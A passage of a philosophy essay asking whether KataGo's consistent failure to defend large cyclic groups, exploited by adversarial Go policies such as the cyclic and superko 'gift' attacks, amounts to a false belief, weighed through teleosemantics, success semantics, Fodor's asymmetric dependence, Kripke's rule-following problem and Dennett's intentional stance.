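The result is more surprising on the self-play reading. If the blind spot had been complete on both sides, the new games would have ended as the value head predicted, with the ring still on the board, and training on them would have confirmed the old estimates. Since the estimates changed a great deal, some of the games must have contradicted them. So at least some of the old estimates were probably wrong about self-play too.

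They may not have been very wrong, though. Suppose that at first White captured a dead ring in only 5 games out of 100. Black's true chance of winning in self-play was then 95%, and an estimate of 99% was only four points too high. But the policy head also learned from those few games, so the next network would capture the ring more often. Black would then win less often, and the value head would be trained toward a lower target. After many rounds the estimate could fall close to zero, even though the first estimate was nearly right about how the first network played.

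The results of the earliest of these games, played before any network had learned from them, would settle the matter. If the self-play reading is correct, the old estimates were about exactly these games. Wu's comments describe the trend in the predictions but do not include the games' results.

The later training also cannot change what the 2022 network's estimates meant. Buckner, in *Forward-Looking Content*, calls teleosemantics "backward-looking" because it grounds content in an agent's evolutionary or learning past. The retrained networks have a different past from the network that Wang and colleagues attacked. Their improvement is evidence about the older network's errors, but it did not help set the standard by which that network was wrong.

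### Whether large rings were too rare to count

Wu guesses that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would be fewer than 57,000 of the roughly 57 million games in KataGo's training. Wu thinks the true frequency was far too low for the network to learn a general way to judge them.

This suggests an objection to the whole approach. If a function comes from what training reinforced, and KataGo's training hardly ever reinforced anything about large rings, then perhaps its estimates have no function in positions with large rings. Those estimates would be neither right nor wrong by the standard of its training, like the readings of a kitchen scale in a centrifuge.

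Taken strictly, the objection is too strong. Wang and colleagues give the number of possible Go positions as about 10^172, and almost every position in the middle of a game has never occurred in an earlier one. If the value head's function covered only positions from its training, it would have no function for most of any new game, including the games KataGo plays superbly.

Biological functions also cover new cases. The length and angle of part of a honeybee's dance indicate the distance and direction of nectar to other bees. For Millikan, each dance gets its content from a general rule that matches dances to locations. A dance for a spot that no bee has visited still has content under that rule, and it is false if there is no nectar there. Millikan also allows new items to derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. A KataGo estimate for a new position could get its content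 in the same way.

The objector can fall back on an argument about kinds of positions. KataGo's training fits the rule "this player will win", but it fits the rule "this player will win, provided that no large ring is in danger" almost as well. The two rules differ only in positions that were very rare in training, so the objector can ask why the function should follow the simpler one.

This question is hard for animals but easier for KataGo, because Wu wrote the target down. At the end of every training game, the program works out the winner from the rules of Go, and the rules for capture and scoring make no exception for rings. When a ring appeared, training penalized the value head by the same formula as in any other game. The later run made rings more frequent, and Wu mentions no change to what the value head had to predict. The standard covered rings from the start, but the network got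 too little practice with them to meet it.

The reply is even simpler on a proposal that Rosa Cao describes, in which a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do, rather than what it was selected for in the past. During training, the value head was under pressure to be right about any position that self-play might reach. That pressure was weak for ring positions, but it still pushed toward the actual result.

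However, only the heads have a written target, and the objection has more force for states deeper inside the network. Suppose some internal state keeps a tally that equals the number of liberties for ordinary groups but is too high for rings. This tally has no training target. Neander's theory is about sensory states, which can be caused by the things they represent, so it doesn't fit a forecast of a result a hundred moves away. It could more plausibly apply to a tally of stones and liberties on the board now.

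On her principle, training could not have selected the tally for a sensitivity it never had. If the tally never responded to the true number of liberties of a ring, its function may only be to respond to whatever pattern it does track, and it may represent that pattern correctly. KataGo's value estimate could then be false even though the tally that led to it was not. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues more generally that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for states that misrepresent in the same way every time.

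## The view that failed play makes the belief false

Success semantics explains a belief's meaning in terms of the success of the actions it leads to. Unlike the function-based theories, it does not take into account how the believer evolved or was trained. So a program with KataGo's weights would have KataGo's beliefs even if someone had found those weights by chance.

### From a chicken to a formula

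Ramsey (1927), in *Facts and Propositions*, gave the example of a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that the chicken's belief that they are poisonous might consist only in avoiding them. The belief would then be true exactly when the behaviour is useful. He did not extend the idea to beliefs that people put into words.

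J. T. Whyte made this into a general theory in "Success Semantics" (1990). A belief leads to action only in combination with a desire, and Whyte holds that the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire. Someone who believes that a flask contains water may drink from it when thirsty or empty it over a small fire, and both actions succeed if the flask contains water. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (2004), Dokic and Engel stress that the results of an action vary with the desire behind it, while the truth condition stays the same.

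Whyte still had to explain, without relying on beliefs, what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991) he proposed that a basic desire is for the outcome that makes the desire go away and makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that produced that outcome. He saw that this was too simple, because good imitation cherries might have both effects on someone who wants real ones. So he added that the outcome must keep these effects however much the agent's perception improves.

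KataGo fits this account only in part. Winning reinforced its play during training, but the 2022 network was frozen, so winning no longer changed it. KataGo also has no state that goes away when it wins. It is simpler to locate the desire in the search, which favours moves with a higher estimated chance of winning.

Chandler objects that Whyte's account can explain the content of basic desires only, whereas working out what a belief means requires knowing the content of every desire it could combine with. This objection seems less serious for KataGo, which has one overriding aim. But having one aim also makes Whyte's account harder to use, because it relies on different desires to show what the successful actions based on a belief have in common.

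### One move, and two beliefs that fit it

None of these philosophers wrote about Go programs, so the formula has to be applied to KataGo from scratch. At move 189 of the game Pelrine annotated, KataGo, whose goal was to win, played elsewhere and lost the ring. If White had been unable to capture the ring even by moving next, playing elsewhere would have kept KataGo's huge lead. The formula therefore gives KataGo the belief that the ring did not need defending that turn, and this belief was false.

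However, KataGo would also have kept the ring if White had left it alone, so the belief "My opponent will not attack it" fits the formula too. The table compares the two beliefs, assuming that White makes no mistakes once it attacks.

| Could White capture the ring by moving next? | Does White attack? | Result | "It does not need defending" | "My opponent will not attack it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
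| no | no | ring survives | true | true |
| no | yes | ring survives | true | false |
| yes | no | ring survives | false | true |
| yes | yes | ring lost | false | false |

If either belief is true, the ring survives, which is all Whyte requires. Ramsey's condition is stricter, because the action must be useful when the belief is true and only then. Neither belief meets this condition, since each is false in one row where the ring survives. The only condition that holds in exactly the first three rows is that the ring does not need defending or the opponent will not attack it, which means that the ring will survive if KataGo leaves it alone. That is a prediction about this game, and it could be true of a ring that a better opponent would capture.

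All these candidates are false in the bottom row, which includes the games lost to the adversary. Success semantics therefore supports the claim that KataGo has a false belief at move 189, whichever candidate is correct. The choice between candidates matters in the third row, where White could capture the ring but doesn't try.

KataGo's play with the other colour might settle what the content of the belief is. Dokic and Engel count the actions that a belief would cause in other circumstances, as well as those it does cause. Suppose KataGo has White, Black owns the ring, and the same state in the network leads KataGo to leave the ring alone. KataGo's search aims to win by more as well as to win, so passing up a large capture is a failure by its own aim. "My opponent will not attack it" can't be the content here, because KataGo is the one who would attack. The forecast can't be the content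 either, because KataGo makes it true by doing nothing and still fails. The condition that makes leaving the ring alone the right choice for both players is that White, moving next, cannot capture it.

I'd be wrong to call this decisive on moves alone,

 because the argument assumes two things that moves do not reveal. One is that the 2022 network really does overlook such captures when it is the attacker. The other is that a single internal state is at work with both colours. If KataGo judges its own rings and its opponent's rings by separate mechanisms, the forecast remains a live candidate for its own.

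González de Prado Salas (*Still Unsuccessful*, 2018) argues that rivals of this kind are a problem for success semantics in general. His example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone with this belief may try to cook pasta in the water, which will fail if the pasta is rotten. Using the water to calibrate a thermometer doesn't depend on the pasta, so comparing the two actions removes the pasta's condition from the belief's content. But very low air pressure would make both actions fail. However many actions we compare, some obstacle may threaten them all, and the formula then makes the absence of that obstacle part of the belief's content.

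González de Prado Salas thinks the problem is worst for agents with few ways to act, such as animals and young children. KataGo also has few, since it can only place a stone or pass. Comparing its play with both colours removes the opponent's inaction from the belief's content but leaves other conditions in. For example, its success with either colour depends on the server not crashing, and nobody would include that in a belief about a ring.

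### Failure without a false belief

Robert Brandom's "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994) objects that ignorance can ruin an action as easily as error can. Dokic and Engel discuss someone who reaches for a glass glued to the table. The attempt fails, but the person need not have believed that the glass was loose, because they may never have considered whether it was.

Whyte answers that anyone who acts also has a general belief that nothing will get in the way. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, replies with a dilemma. If this extra belief is supposed to move people to act, they don't need it. They only need to lack the belief that something will stop them, and people often try things they think may fail. If the extra belief is instead defined as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory becomes empty. González de Prado Salas disagrees with the second point, arguing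 that we could still learn what the other beliefs mean by comparing different actions.

KataGo could be in the position of the person with the glass. Playing elsewhere shows that it did not represent the ring as in danger, but not that it represented the ring as safe. It might have had no representation of the ring at all, like the frog that starves among motionless flies.

Unlike the person with the glass, KataGo has something close to Whyte's general belief. When it searches, its estimate for playing elsewhere amounts to "if I play here, I will probably win". González de Prado Salas accepts that success semantics works for beliefs of the form "if I do this now, I will succeed", since their truth conditions are the action's success conditions. He doubts that we can get from them to ordinary beliefs about how things are. Similarly, KataGo's mistaken expectation of winning doesn't establish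 that it had a false belief about the ring, because the expectation might have come from a false representation of the ring or from no representation of it at all.

The estimate is also a matter of degree. Dokic and Engel restrict the formula to full beliefs, because even a well-founded belief that rain is 50% likely does not guarantee that staying at home will turn out well. They hold that we first find a belief's content by asking what would make the agent's actions succeed if the agent believed it fully, and then assign a degree. On this approach, losing the ring shows that "this group does not need defending" was false, but does not by itself show that 99% confidence was wrong.

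An agent's own later mistakes can also make an action fail when the belief behind it is true. Suppose that a few moves before move 189, KataGo correctly judged that the ring did not need defending on that turn and left it alone. It still lost the game, because it failed to defend the ring at move 189. If every action in a lost game counted as a failure, the formula would count that earlier judgement as false. The standard reply is to compare many actions that share the belief but not the later mistake. This is possible in principle with KataGo, since anyone can restart the game from the earlier position and let a stronger player take over.

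### Nanay's narrower version

Nanay gives up the claim that truth guarantees success. He also limits the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide an action. To pick up an apple, I need to represent where it is, how large it is and roughly how heavy it is. If I get these right, I am more likely to succeed, even if I am wrong about everything else, though I may still fail. On Nanay's account, the correctness condition of such a state is the condition that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed.

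This version probably does not apply to KataGo's judgement about the ring. Nanay says that the state guiding a slap represents where the man's face is but not who he is, which is represented by beliefs earlier in the causal chain. The immediate cause of KataGo's move is a count of playouts for each available point. By the same reasoning, that count concerns where to play, and any judgement about a ring on the other side of the board comes earlier in the chain.

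If we apply the probability test to those earlier states, both rival beliefs become candidates again. González de Prado Salas points out that a frog in the Northern Hemisphere is more likely to catch the fly it snaps at if the fly is in that hemisphere too. Nobody thinks the frog represents the fly as being in the Northern Hemisphere. Many conditions raise the chance of success, and the theory needs a way to choose among them.

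Choosing the condition that makes the biggest difference to winning does not work as a way to settle what KataGo believes. Suppose that half the rings it leaves alone need defending, that opponents attack only 1% of rings, and that KataGo wins 98% of games in which it keeps the ring and none in which it loses it. Its chance of winning is 98% if the ring does not need defending and about 97% if it does, but 98% if the opponent does not attack and only 49% if the opponent does. Against these opponents, "my opponent will not attack it" makes a much bigger difference than "it does not need defending". Against an adversary that always attacks, only the need for defence makes a difference. The content of KataGo's belief would therefore change with its opponent, although the network has no information about who the opponent is.

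### An error that cost almost nothing

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they did. If KataGo wrongly left a ring alone and the opponent missed the capture, KataGo kept the ring and gained an extra move elsewhere, so the error could even have helped it slightly.

If success were enough for truth, the same belief about the same position would be true against an ordinary opponent and false against the adversary. Defenders of the theory do not accept this. González de Prado Salas gives the example of someone who believes a four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte replies to such cases, as do Dokic and Engel, that a false belief can lead to success on one occasion, but not all the actions it could lead to would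 succeed. Leaving a vulnerable ring alone fails against any opponent who finds the capture. On this reply, KataGo's belief was already false in the games it won, and the adversary only exploited the error.

The reply works if KataGo believed that the ring did not need defending, but not if it believed that the ring would survive the current game, because in those earlier games the ring did survive. Whether its belief was false during its years of success therefore depends on the argument from its play with both colours, which depends in turn on facts about the network that the games don't show.

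Simon Blackburn's version of the theory allows another reply. He counts only successes that are not accidental, and takes the belief's content from whatever explains them. When KataGo leaves a group alone and the group survives, the usual reason is that the group was safe. A ring that survives because the opponent overlooked a capture looks like a lucky exception. González de Prado Salas objects that it is hard to tell normal successes from lucky ones without already knowing what the belief means. Survival through an overlooked capture is an exception among all groups, but it may have been the normal outcome for vulnerable rings in self-play.

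### Saving a group without noticing the danger

The early 6-block network, which Wang and colleagues call cp39, shows the opposite combination. When the adversary was starting to beat later networks with traps for large groups, cp39 was harder to beat, apparently because its needless defensive moves sometimes saved the group.

The team's Go expert found that cp39 often captured the loose stones around its group unnecessarily, when other moves would have gained more points. It also still lost some of the games. He concluded that cp39 had probably not noticed the trap and was saving its groups by habit. This is a hypothesis based on only five games against each opponent at each stage of training. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about search by noting that a person who hates mushrooms is less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognize it.

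Success semantics gets cp39 wrong if it is applied to a single move. The capture saved the group and was needed only because the group was in danger, so Ramsey's formula suggests that cp39 believed the group was in danger. A defender of success semantics can answer by looking at more of cp39's moves. If cp39 makes the same captures beside safe groups, what the moves have in common is that cp39 can take a stone, whether or not the group is in danger. Its belief is then "I can capture this stone", which is true, and saving the group is a side effect.

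This answer fits the formula only if we give cp39 a further desire to capture stones, because being able to capture a stone guarantees that cp39 gets the stone but not that it wins. Chandler thinks Whyte cannot explain secondary desires of this kind.

Minimal pairs of positions would test the expert's hypothesis. In one position the group would need the capture to survive, and in the other it would already be safe. If cp39 made the capture equally often in both, its success would be no evidence that it represented the danger. If it made the capture more often when the group needed it, that would be a reason, on this theory, to think cp39 was at least somewhat sensitive to the threat.

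### Which parts of KataGo the theory can reach

Whyte's formula gives content only to states that would combine with a desire to cause action. When KataGo searches, the value head's estimates are good candidates, because they guide the choice of move and the search supplies the aim of winning. The policy head's output also affects the choice, but it is closer to an inclination than to a belief, because it does not estimate anything on the board.

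Without search, KataGo picks its move from the policy head's probabilities, and the value head has no influence. The adversary won every game against the defended version playing this way. The estimates of near-certain victory would have played no part in those losses, so if a false belief caused them, it must be in whatever produced the policy head's probabilities. The value estimates would still guide KataGo's moves if someone turned the search on, but a defender of this view who relies on that makes the content of an estimate depend on a setting that the user chooses.

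The difficulty is greatest for the ownership head, whose output comes closest to being about the ring but, as Wang and colleagues report, plays no part in choosing moves. If the head predicts that the ring will survive and the opponent captures it, the prediction did not contribute to the loss. By Whyte's formula, the prediction has no truth condition, because it causes no actions whose success such a condition could guarantee.

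Many human beliefs also seem idle, such as a belief about what a distant ancestor ate for breakfast. But a person would act on that belief if someone offered a prize for the right answer, which is enough for Whyte. No change in KataGo's goal would connect its ownership output to its moves; someone would have to rewrite the program. On a server where KataGo proposes which stones are dead, its ownership predictions could have a use if the program based those proposals on them. The predictions would then have success conditions, but only for scoring finished games, not for defending a ring.

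The function-based theories can treat an idle prediction as false, because the ownership head has its own training target. Under success semantics, researchers would have to look for the belief in the earlier layers, which all the heads share. A state there might affect both the ownership prediction and the choice of move. If that state led KataGo to leave rings undefended, it would have a truth condition by Whyte's formula, and the ownership head could help researchers find it even though the head's output is idle. But the ownership prediction and the choice of move might instead depend on different states. A confident prediction that KataGo will keep the ring would then not help explain why KataGo failed to defend it.

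## The view that KataGo is right about something else, or has no view of the group

The function-based theories and success semantics can both explain KataGo's failure to defend its ring as the result of a false state. There are two ways to dispute this explanation. The first is to accept that some state in the network led KataGo to leave the ring alone, but argue that what the state represented was true of the ring. The second is to argue that the network had no state about the ring, so it represented nothing false about it.

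### Safe, or joined in a large ring

Suppose that a state S in the 2022 network leads KataGo to leave a group alone. S occurs when a group is safe and also when it is a large ring in danger. The obvious reading is that S means "this group is safe", which was false of the ring. But S might mean "this group is safe or joined in a large ring", which was true of it.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It arises for causal theories of content, which say that a mental symbol means "dog" because dogs cause it. A fox in bad light can also cause the symbol. If every cause counts toward the meaning, the symbol means "dog or fox", and someone who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known version of the problem to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

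One response is that only the symbol's causes in normal conditions determine its meaning. Large rings are rare, so they might not count toward what S means. Fodor objected that this leaves open what the symbol means in abnormal conditions. Even if it means "dog" in good light, we still need to explain why it doesn't mean "dog or fox" in bad light. Similarly, S might mean "safe" on ordinary boards and "safe or joined in a large ring" on boards where a large ring appears.

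Dretske proposed in 1981 that whatever causes a symbol during a period of learning fixes its meaning, so that later causes can produce errors. Critics reply that people and animals never clearly stop learning, but the 2022 network did stop. Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. If a fox had turned up just before training ended, it would have triggered the symbol too, so the pupil might as well have learned "dog or fox". We could say that the teacher meant the pupil to learn "dog", but then the theory relies on the teacher's thoughts, whose content it also has to explain.

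The number of endangered rings in KataGo's training matters. A single one late in training would have triggered S and hardly changed the weights. But KataGo's later training on ring positions changed its predictions for many of them, so more rings in the original training would probably have weakened the link between rings and S. The results of finished games corrected the predictions, without anyone having to decide what S should mean. This supports interpreting S as "safe", provided that the predictions changed because S stopped occurring with endangered rings. Other parts of the network may instead have learned to override S.

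### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does not rely on history. Foxes cause the dog symbol only because people mistake them for dogs, so if dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too. If foxes stopped causing it, dogs would carry on. On this theory, a symbol means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on it in return.
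3. The dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the link with Xs would break the other links at once.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating is not a thought about food.

For S to mean "safe", endangered rings must produce S only because safe groups do. This requires that safe groups could still produce S if endangered rings did not. KataGo's retraining gives some support to this, because KataGo still played ordinary Go at a superhuman level afterwards. The condition also requires that endangered rings would stop producing S if safe groups stopped producing it. Testing this would mean altering the 2022 network so that safe groups no longer produced S, then checking whether endangered rings still did.

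Even if both halves held, S might not mean "safe". Suppose that safe groups produce S only by producing a high tally of liberties somewhere in the network. If high tallies stopped producing S, safe groups would stop producing it too. But if safe groups stopped producing high tallies, high tallies with other causes would still produce S. Under Fodor's conditions, S then means "the tally is high", which may have been true of the ring. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for thoughts about dogs, which dogs cause only through how they look or sound. If many different signs of safety produce S, there is no single link on which the others depend, so S has no meaning under these conditions.

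A deeper problem is that a group's safety depends on what would happen under correct play, which makes it a mathematical fact about the arrangement of the stones. The stones can affect the network, but it is hard to see how that fact could have an effect of its own. Causal theories have the same difficulty with addition and negation. Defenders of these theories usually say that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, and that thoughts about abstract relations get their meaning in some other way. If that applies to "safe", asymmetric dependence cannot settle what S means.

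### A rule that fits every answer

Saul Kripke drew a more general doubt from Wittgenstein in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it as a challenge to the idea that there are any facts about what words mean or what thoughts are about. Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defined an operation, "quus", that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both operations. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes that answer right, since 5 would be right if the person had meant "quus" all along.

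We can define a similar word for Go. A group is "quafe" if it is safe or joined in a large ring. KataGo's treatment of ordinary groups fits both "safe" and "quafe". But Kripke's person gives the normal answer to the new sum, whereas KataGo treats a ring as safe, which is the equivalent of answering 5. "Quafe" therefore fits KataGo's record better than "safe" does, even though Kripke's original rule was deliberately bizarre.

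This supports "quafe" less than it seems to. Kripke objected to the view that people mean whatever rule fits the answers they are disposed to give, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. On that view, a consistent mistake would be the correct use of a different rule. KataGo also consistently misjudged the scoring in the pass attack, so we would have to build an exception for that into its rule too, and with enough exceptions no network could be wrong.

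Kripke thought that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended. This gives two answers for KataGo. Its estimate can be wrong by the training targets Wu wrote. But nobody wrote the rule the trained weights follow, and the computer carried out its calculations correctly when KataGo misjudged the ring.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) uses Kripke's challenge to ask whether models have learned a rule, with addition as one of its test cases. It compares a training objective to a disposition, because both cover new cases, but notes that this leaves open how we know the disposition is for "plus" and not "quus". It also notes that an ongoing practice holds speakers to a rule, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements.

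KataGo falls between the two. The 2022 network could not learn from anyone's corrections, so it was not held to a rule by a practice of correction. But the standard it failed was the rules of Go, which apply even to cyclic groups that nobody has judged, rather than a fixed list of answers.

### Being wrong in the same way every time

KataGo's error is so consistent that reinterpreting S may seem more natural than calling it false every time. Mendelovici objects to theories that force us to do this, and she distinguishes reliability from truth. An aptitude test can give the same person nearly the same score every time without measuring aptitude. Likewise, a mental state might respond to the same things every time and always be false. For example, if nothing is really coloured, every experience of red is false, but it still helps people find a car that looks red in a car park.

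Mendelovici calls theories like Dretske's, Millikan's and Fodor's tracking theories, because they derive a state's content from what it detects or correlates with in suitable conditions. These theories imply that the experience of red is true, because it represents something the car does have, such as the way its surface reflects light. A function-based theory can allow the experience to be false if the world has changed since our ancestors' time. But the new correlation would also be useful, so selection would eventually change the content to match it.

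Mendelovici's *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016) gives an example closer to KataGo's case. People may think heaviness belongs to an object itself, although the feeling of heaviness tracks how hard the object is to lift on Earth. They then wrongly expect it to be just as hard to lift on the Moon. S might similarly represent a group as impossible to capture while tracking whether KataGo captures such groups in self-play. Playing against the adversary would then correspond to lifting the object on the Moon. Mendelovici thinks we should use evidence to decide whether a state represents more than it tracks, and that a theory of content shouldn't rule this out in advance.

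Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that function-based theories can accommodate most repeated errors. Cockroaches flee when hairs on the abdomen detect fast-moving air. Most of these alarms are probably false, but evolution preserved the mechanism because a predator was sometimes there. Artiga also discusses the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. The visual system evolved because it usually gets sizes right, and the illusion is a by-product.

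KataGo's error could be a by-product in the same way. Training would have preserved S because it usually marked safe groups, even though it also occurred with endangered rings. Mendelovici agrees that function-based theories can handle the Ebbinghaus illusion, but she doubts that the illusion is a case of reliable misrepresentation. Her 2016 definition requires every use of a representation to ascribe its property to be false, but the state that gets this circle's size wrong is correct about other circles. S is also correct about most groups, so KataGo's error is more like an illusion.

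Mendelovici and Artiga still disagree about cases where every use of a representation is false. Artiga thinks that ruling them out merely restates the function-based theory. Mendelovici replies that an immediate consequence of a theory can still be unacceptable. Their disagreement would matter here if the network had a separate state that occurred only with large rings, which would be false every time if it meant "safe". But if S also occurs with ordinary safe groups, the repeated error is no reason to give it a disjunctive content.

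### Patterns that people do not use

People who study image recognition have also asked whether a network's apparent errors are correct responses to something else. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network fail, such as a photograph of a dog that looks unchanged to people but that the network labels "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that such alterations can exploit patterns that occur more often in pictures of cats but that people do not use to recognize them.

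In their main experiment, they altered training images until an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled each image to match the mistake, so the labels looked wrong to a person. In one version with ten categories, a new network trained only on these images labelled about 63% of ordinary test images correctly. It must have learned something from the alterations that also held for ordinary images.

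Buckner suggested in 2020 that networks might find real patterns that people cannot perceive, and that some scientific discoveries could depend on them. But other patterns they find might be artefacts of the networks, like lens flare in a photograph. He pointed out that artefacts can also be useful for prediction, so predictive success alone does not show whether a pattern is real or an artefact.

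In 2023, however, Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained by methods other than classifying labelled images. Veerabadran and colleagues found the same year that subtle alterations designed to fool networks also slightly shift people's judgements in the same direction, so people may be somewhat sensitive to the patterns too.

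If KataGo's response to rings were like the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a closed ring would be a real sign of safety that human players had overlooked. This is unlikely, because those patterns were common in the training images, whereas KataGo saw very few large rings. The adversary also captured the rings that KataGo treated as safe. KataGo's overrating of rings is more plausibly an artefact, a side effect of a procedure that works on ordinary groups. In that case, the rating would not be accurate about anything else.

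### No representation of the ring

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. They say this to explain why the programs lose, without defending a theory of content. Taken literally, though, the remark suggests that KataGo has no state that represents the ring, just as a frog that starves among motionless flies has no state that represents the flies.

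Part of their evidence comes from nine rounds of training. In each round, a KataGo network learned to resist the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat that network. With at least 16 visits per move, each network usually beat the adversary it had trained against. But new adversaries won with other kinds of ring, often with a different group inside. These differences barely matter to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks had learned did not carry over smoothly from one variation to another.

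This is good evidence that the networks had no general representation of cyclic groups, but they may still have represented something about a particular ring. Similarly, a child who knows nothing about dogs in general can mistake a particular dog for a lamb.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no cyclic group. They call it the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This error looks more like a missing representation. The researchers trained the adversary against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, using 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move.

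The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition. In its positional form, the rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. In its situational form, the arrangement counts as repeated only if it is also the same player's turn. The bottom edge of a board shows how this matters, with KataGo playing Black (X):

```
O O O X X     (this row stays the same)

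O . X . X     Black to move
O X X . X     Black adds a second stone: the gift
O . . O X     White captures both stones
O . X . X     Black retakes one stone
```

The last row is the same as the row before the gift, so positional superko forbids Black's final move. White can then play where Black wanted to retake, which makes the empty point to the left an eye. If White's group already has an eye elsewhere, it is now alive. Situational superko allows Black to retake, because it was Black's turn before the gift and would now be White's. Even then, the gift achieves no more than passing would have.

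*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so that another such offer would bring the adversary's dead group back to life. KataGo made that offer at move 344. KataGo was still ahead after that, but it repeated the mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

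Pelrine also won with this attack when KataGo played with one visit per move. He prepared three places for a gift, and KataGo revived his groups in two of them. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never gave him the stones.

The network's inputs include the rules in force and a mark on any move that superko forbids. The retake becomes illegal only after White has captured the two stones, so to avoid the gift the network would have to predict the ban before the mark appears. Wu examined its raw predictions in these positions and found they did not vary with the superko rule. He suspects that it overgeneralizes from ordinary games, where similar shapes are fairly common and harmless and the choice of superko rule almost never matters.

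Wu found that KataGo's error in ring positions consistently disappears when he breaks the ring but keeps the inside group surrounded. The predictions therefore change in response to a difference that should not affect the judgement, whereas in gift positions they stay the same despite a difference that decides the game.

KataGo's outputs depend on whether a group forms a ring, even if no state in the network represents it as one. If KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties, for example, it represents the group falsely, whether or not it represents the group as a ring.

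### What produces the 99%

The value head must output a probability for every position, and the ownership head must output a number for every point, so a confident output does not prove that the network has any information about a particular group. If it had none, training would push its prediction for the group toward the rate at which similar groups survive in self-play. For example, if 99 out of 100 large groups survived, a network whose only information about a group was that it was large would give it a 99% chance of survival.

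This could explain KataGo's confidence in the gift positions, because the shapes there are usually harmless, but it does not explain its errors about rings. A network that relied on the general survival rate of large groups would be just as confident about a broken ring in similar danger, but KataGo evaluates broken rings correctly. It can therefore recognize the danger to such groups, and closing the ring somehow cancels or outweighs that recognition. Anyone who holds that KataGo has no view of the ring has to explain how an absence of information could have that effect.

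The 99% win estimate raises a different problem for the disjunctive reading. "This group is safe or joined in a large ring" can be true when the opponent is about to capture the group, so it gives no reason to be nearly certain of winning. If S has that content, the later layers use it as if it meant only "safe", and the value estimate is false even though S is true. For the estimate to be true as well, it would need a disjunctive content too, such as "Black will win or has a large ring". That content does not match the estimate's training, which scored it only on who won.

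Go players say that KataGo misjudges these rings. Both denials are compatible with what they say, because the figure on the screen can have a meaning by convention, whatever the states inside the network mean. When an analysis program displays "Black 99%", players take it to mean that Black is almost certainly winning. The figure is false by that convention once Black's ring is dead and the game is lost. But the convention can't determine what the network's states mean, since someone could relabel the figure "Black's share of self-play wins" without changing any of the weights.

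## The view that belief is whatever best explains the play

Daniel Dennett held that a system is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one, and that its beliefs are the ones included in the most predictive interpretation of it. He denied that a belief has to be a particular state inside the believer, so on his view KataGo could have a false belief about its ring even if no single state in the network meant "this group is safe".

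Dennett's best-known illustration is a chess program. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. No line of the program stated such a policy; the tendency came from many other instructions working together.

### Three ways to predict a machine

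*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, we predict the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that each part works as designed and predict the move by following the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational agent and ask what it should believe given its information, what it should want, and which move would then make most sense. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

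We can apply the intentional stance to almost anything if we choose suitable beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, which we already knew. Treating something as a believer is worthwhile when it gives us predictions that we couldn't easily get another way. In chess, this approach often can't single out one move, but it can narrow the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones.

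An amateur can't use the intentional stance to predict KataGo's exact moves, because that would mean finding the moves of a much stronger player. The amateur can still predict that KataGo will defend a large group when the game depends on it. This prediction fails at move 189 of the game that Pelrine annotated. Dennett says that when people surprise us in this way, we usually revise our view of what they know or want before we question their rationality. The obvious revision here is that KataGo thinks the ring is safe.

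### What the ascription predicts

Human players who use the cyclic attack rely on this revision to plan it. They expect KataGo to close the ring when closing it gains something, leave it alone while they surround it, and spend its turns on points elsewhere. Combined with the aim of winning, the belief suggests that KataGo will play wherever the most points are if the ring needs no help, whereas the rule "KataGo does not defend rings" only excludes defensive moves.

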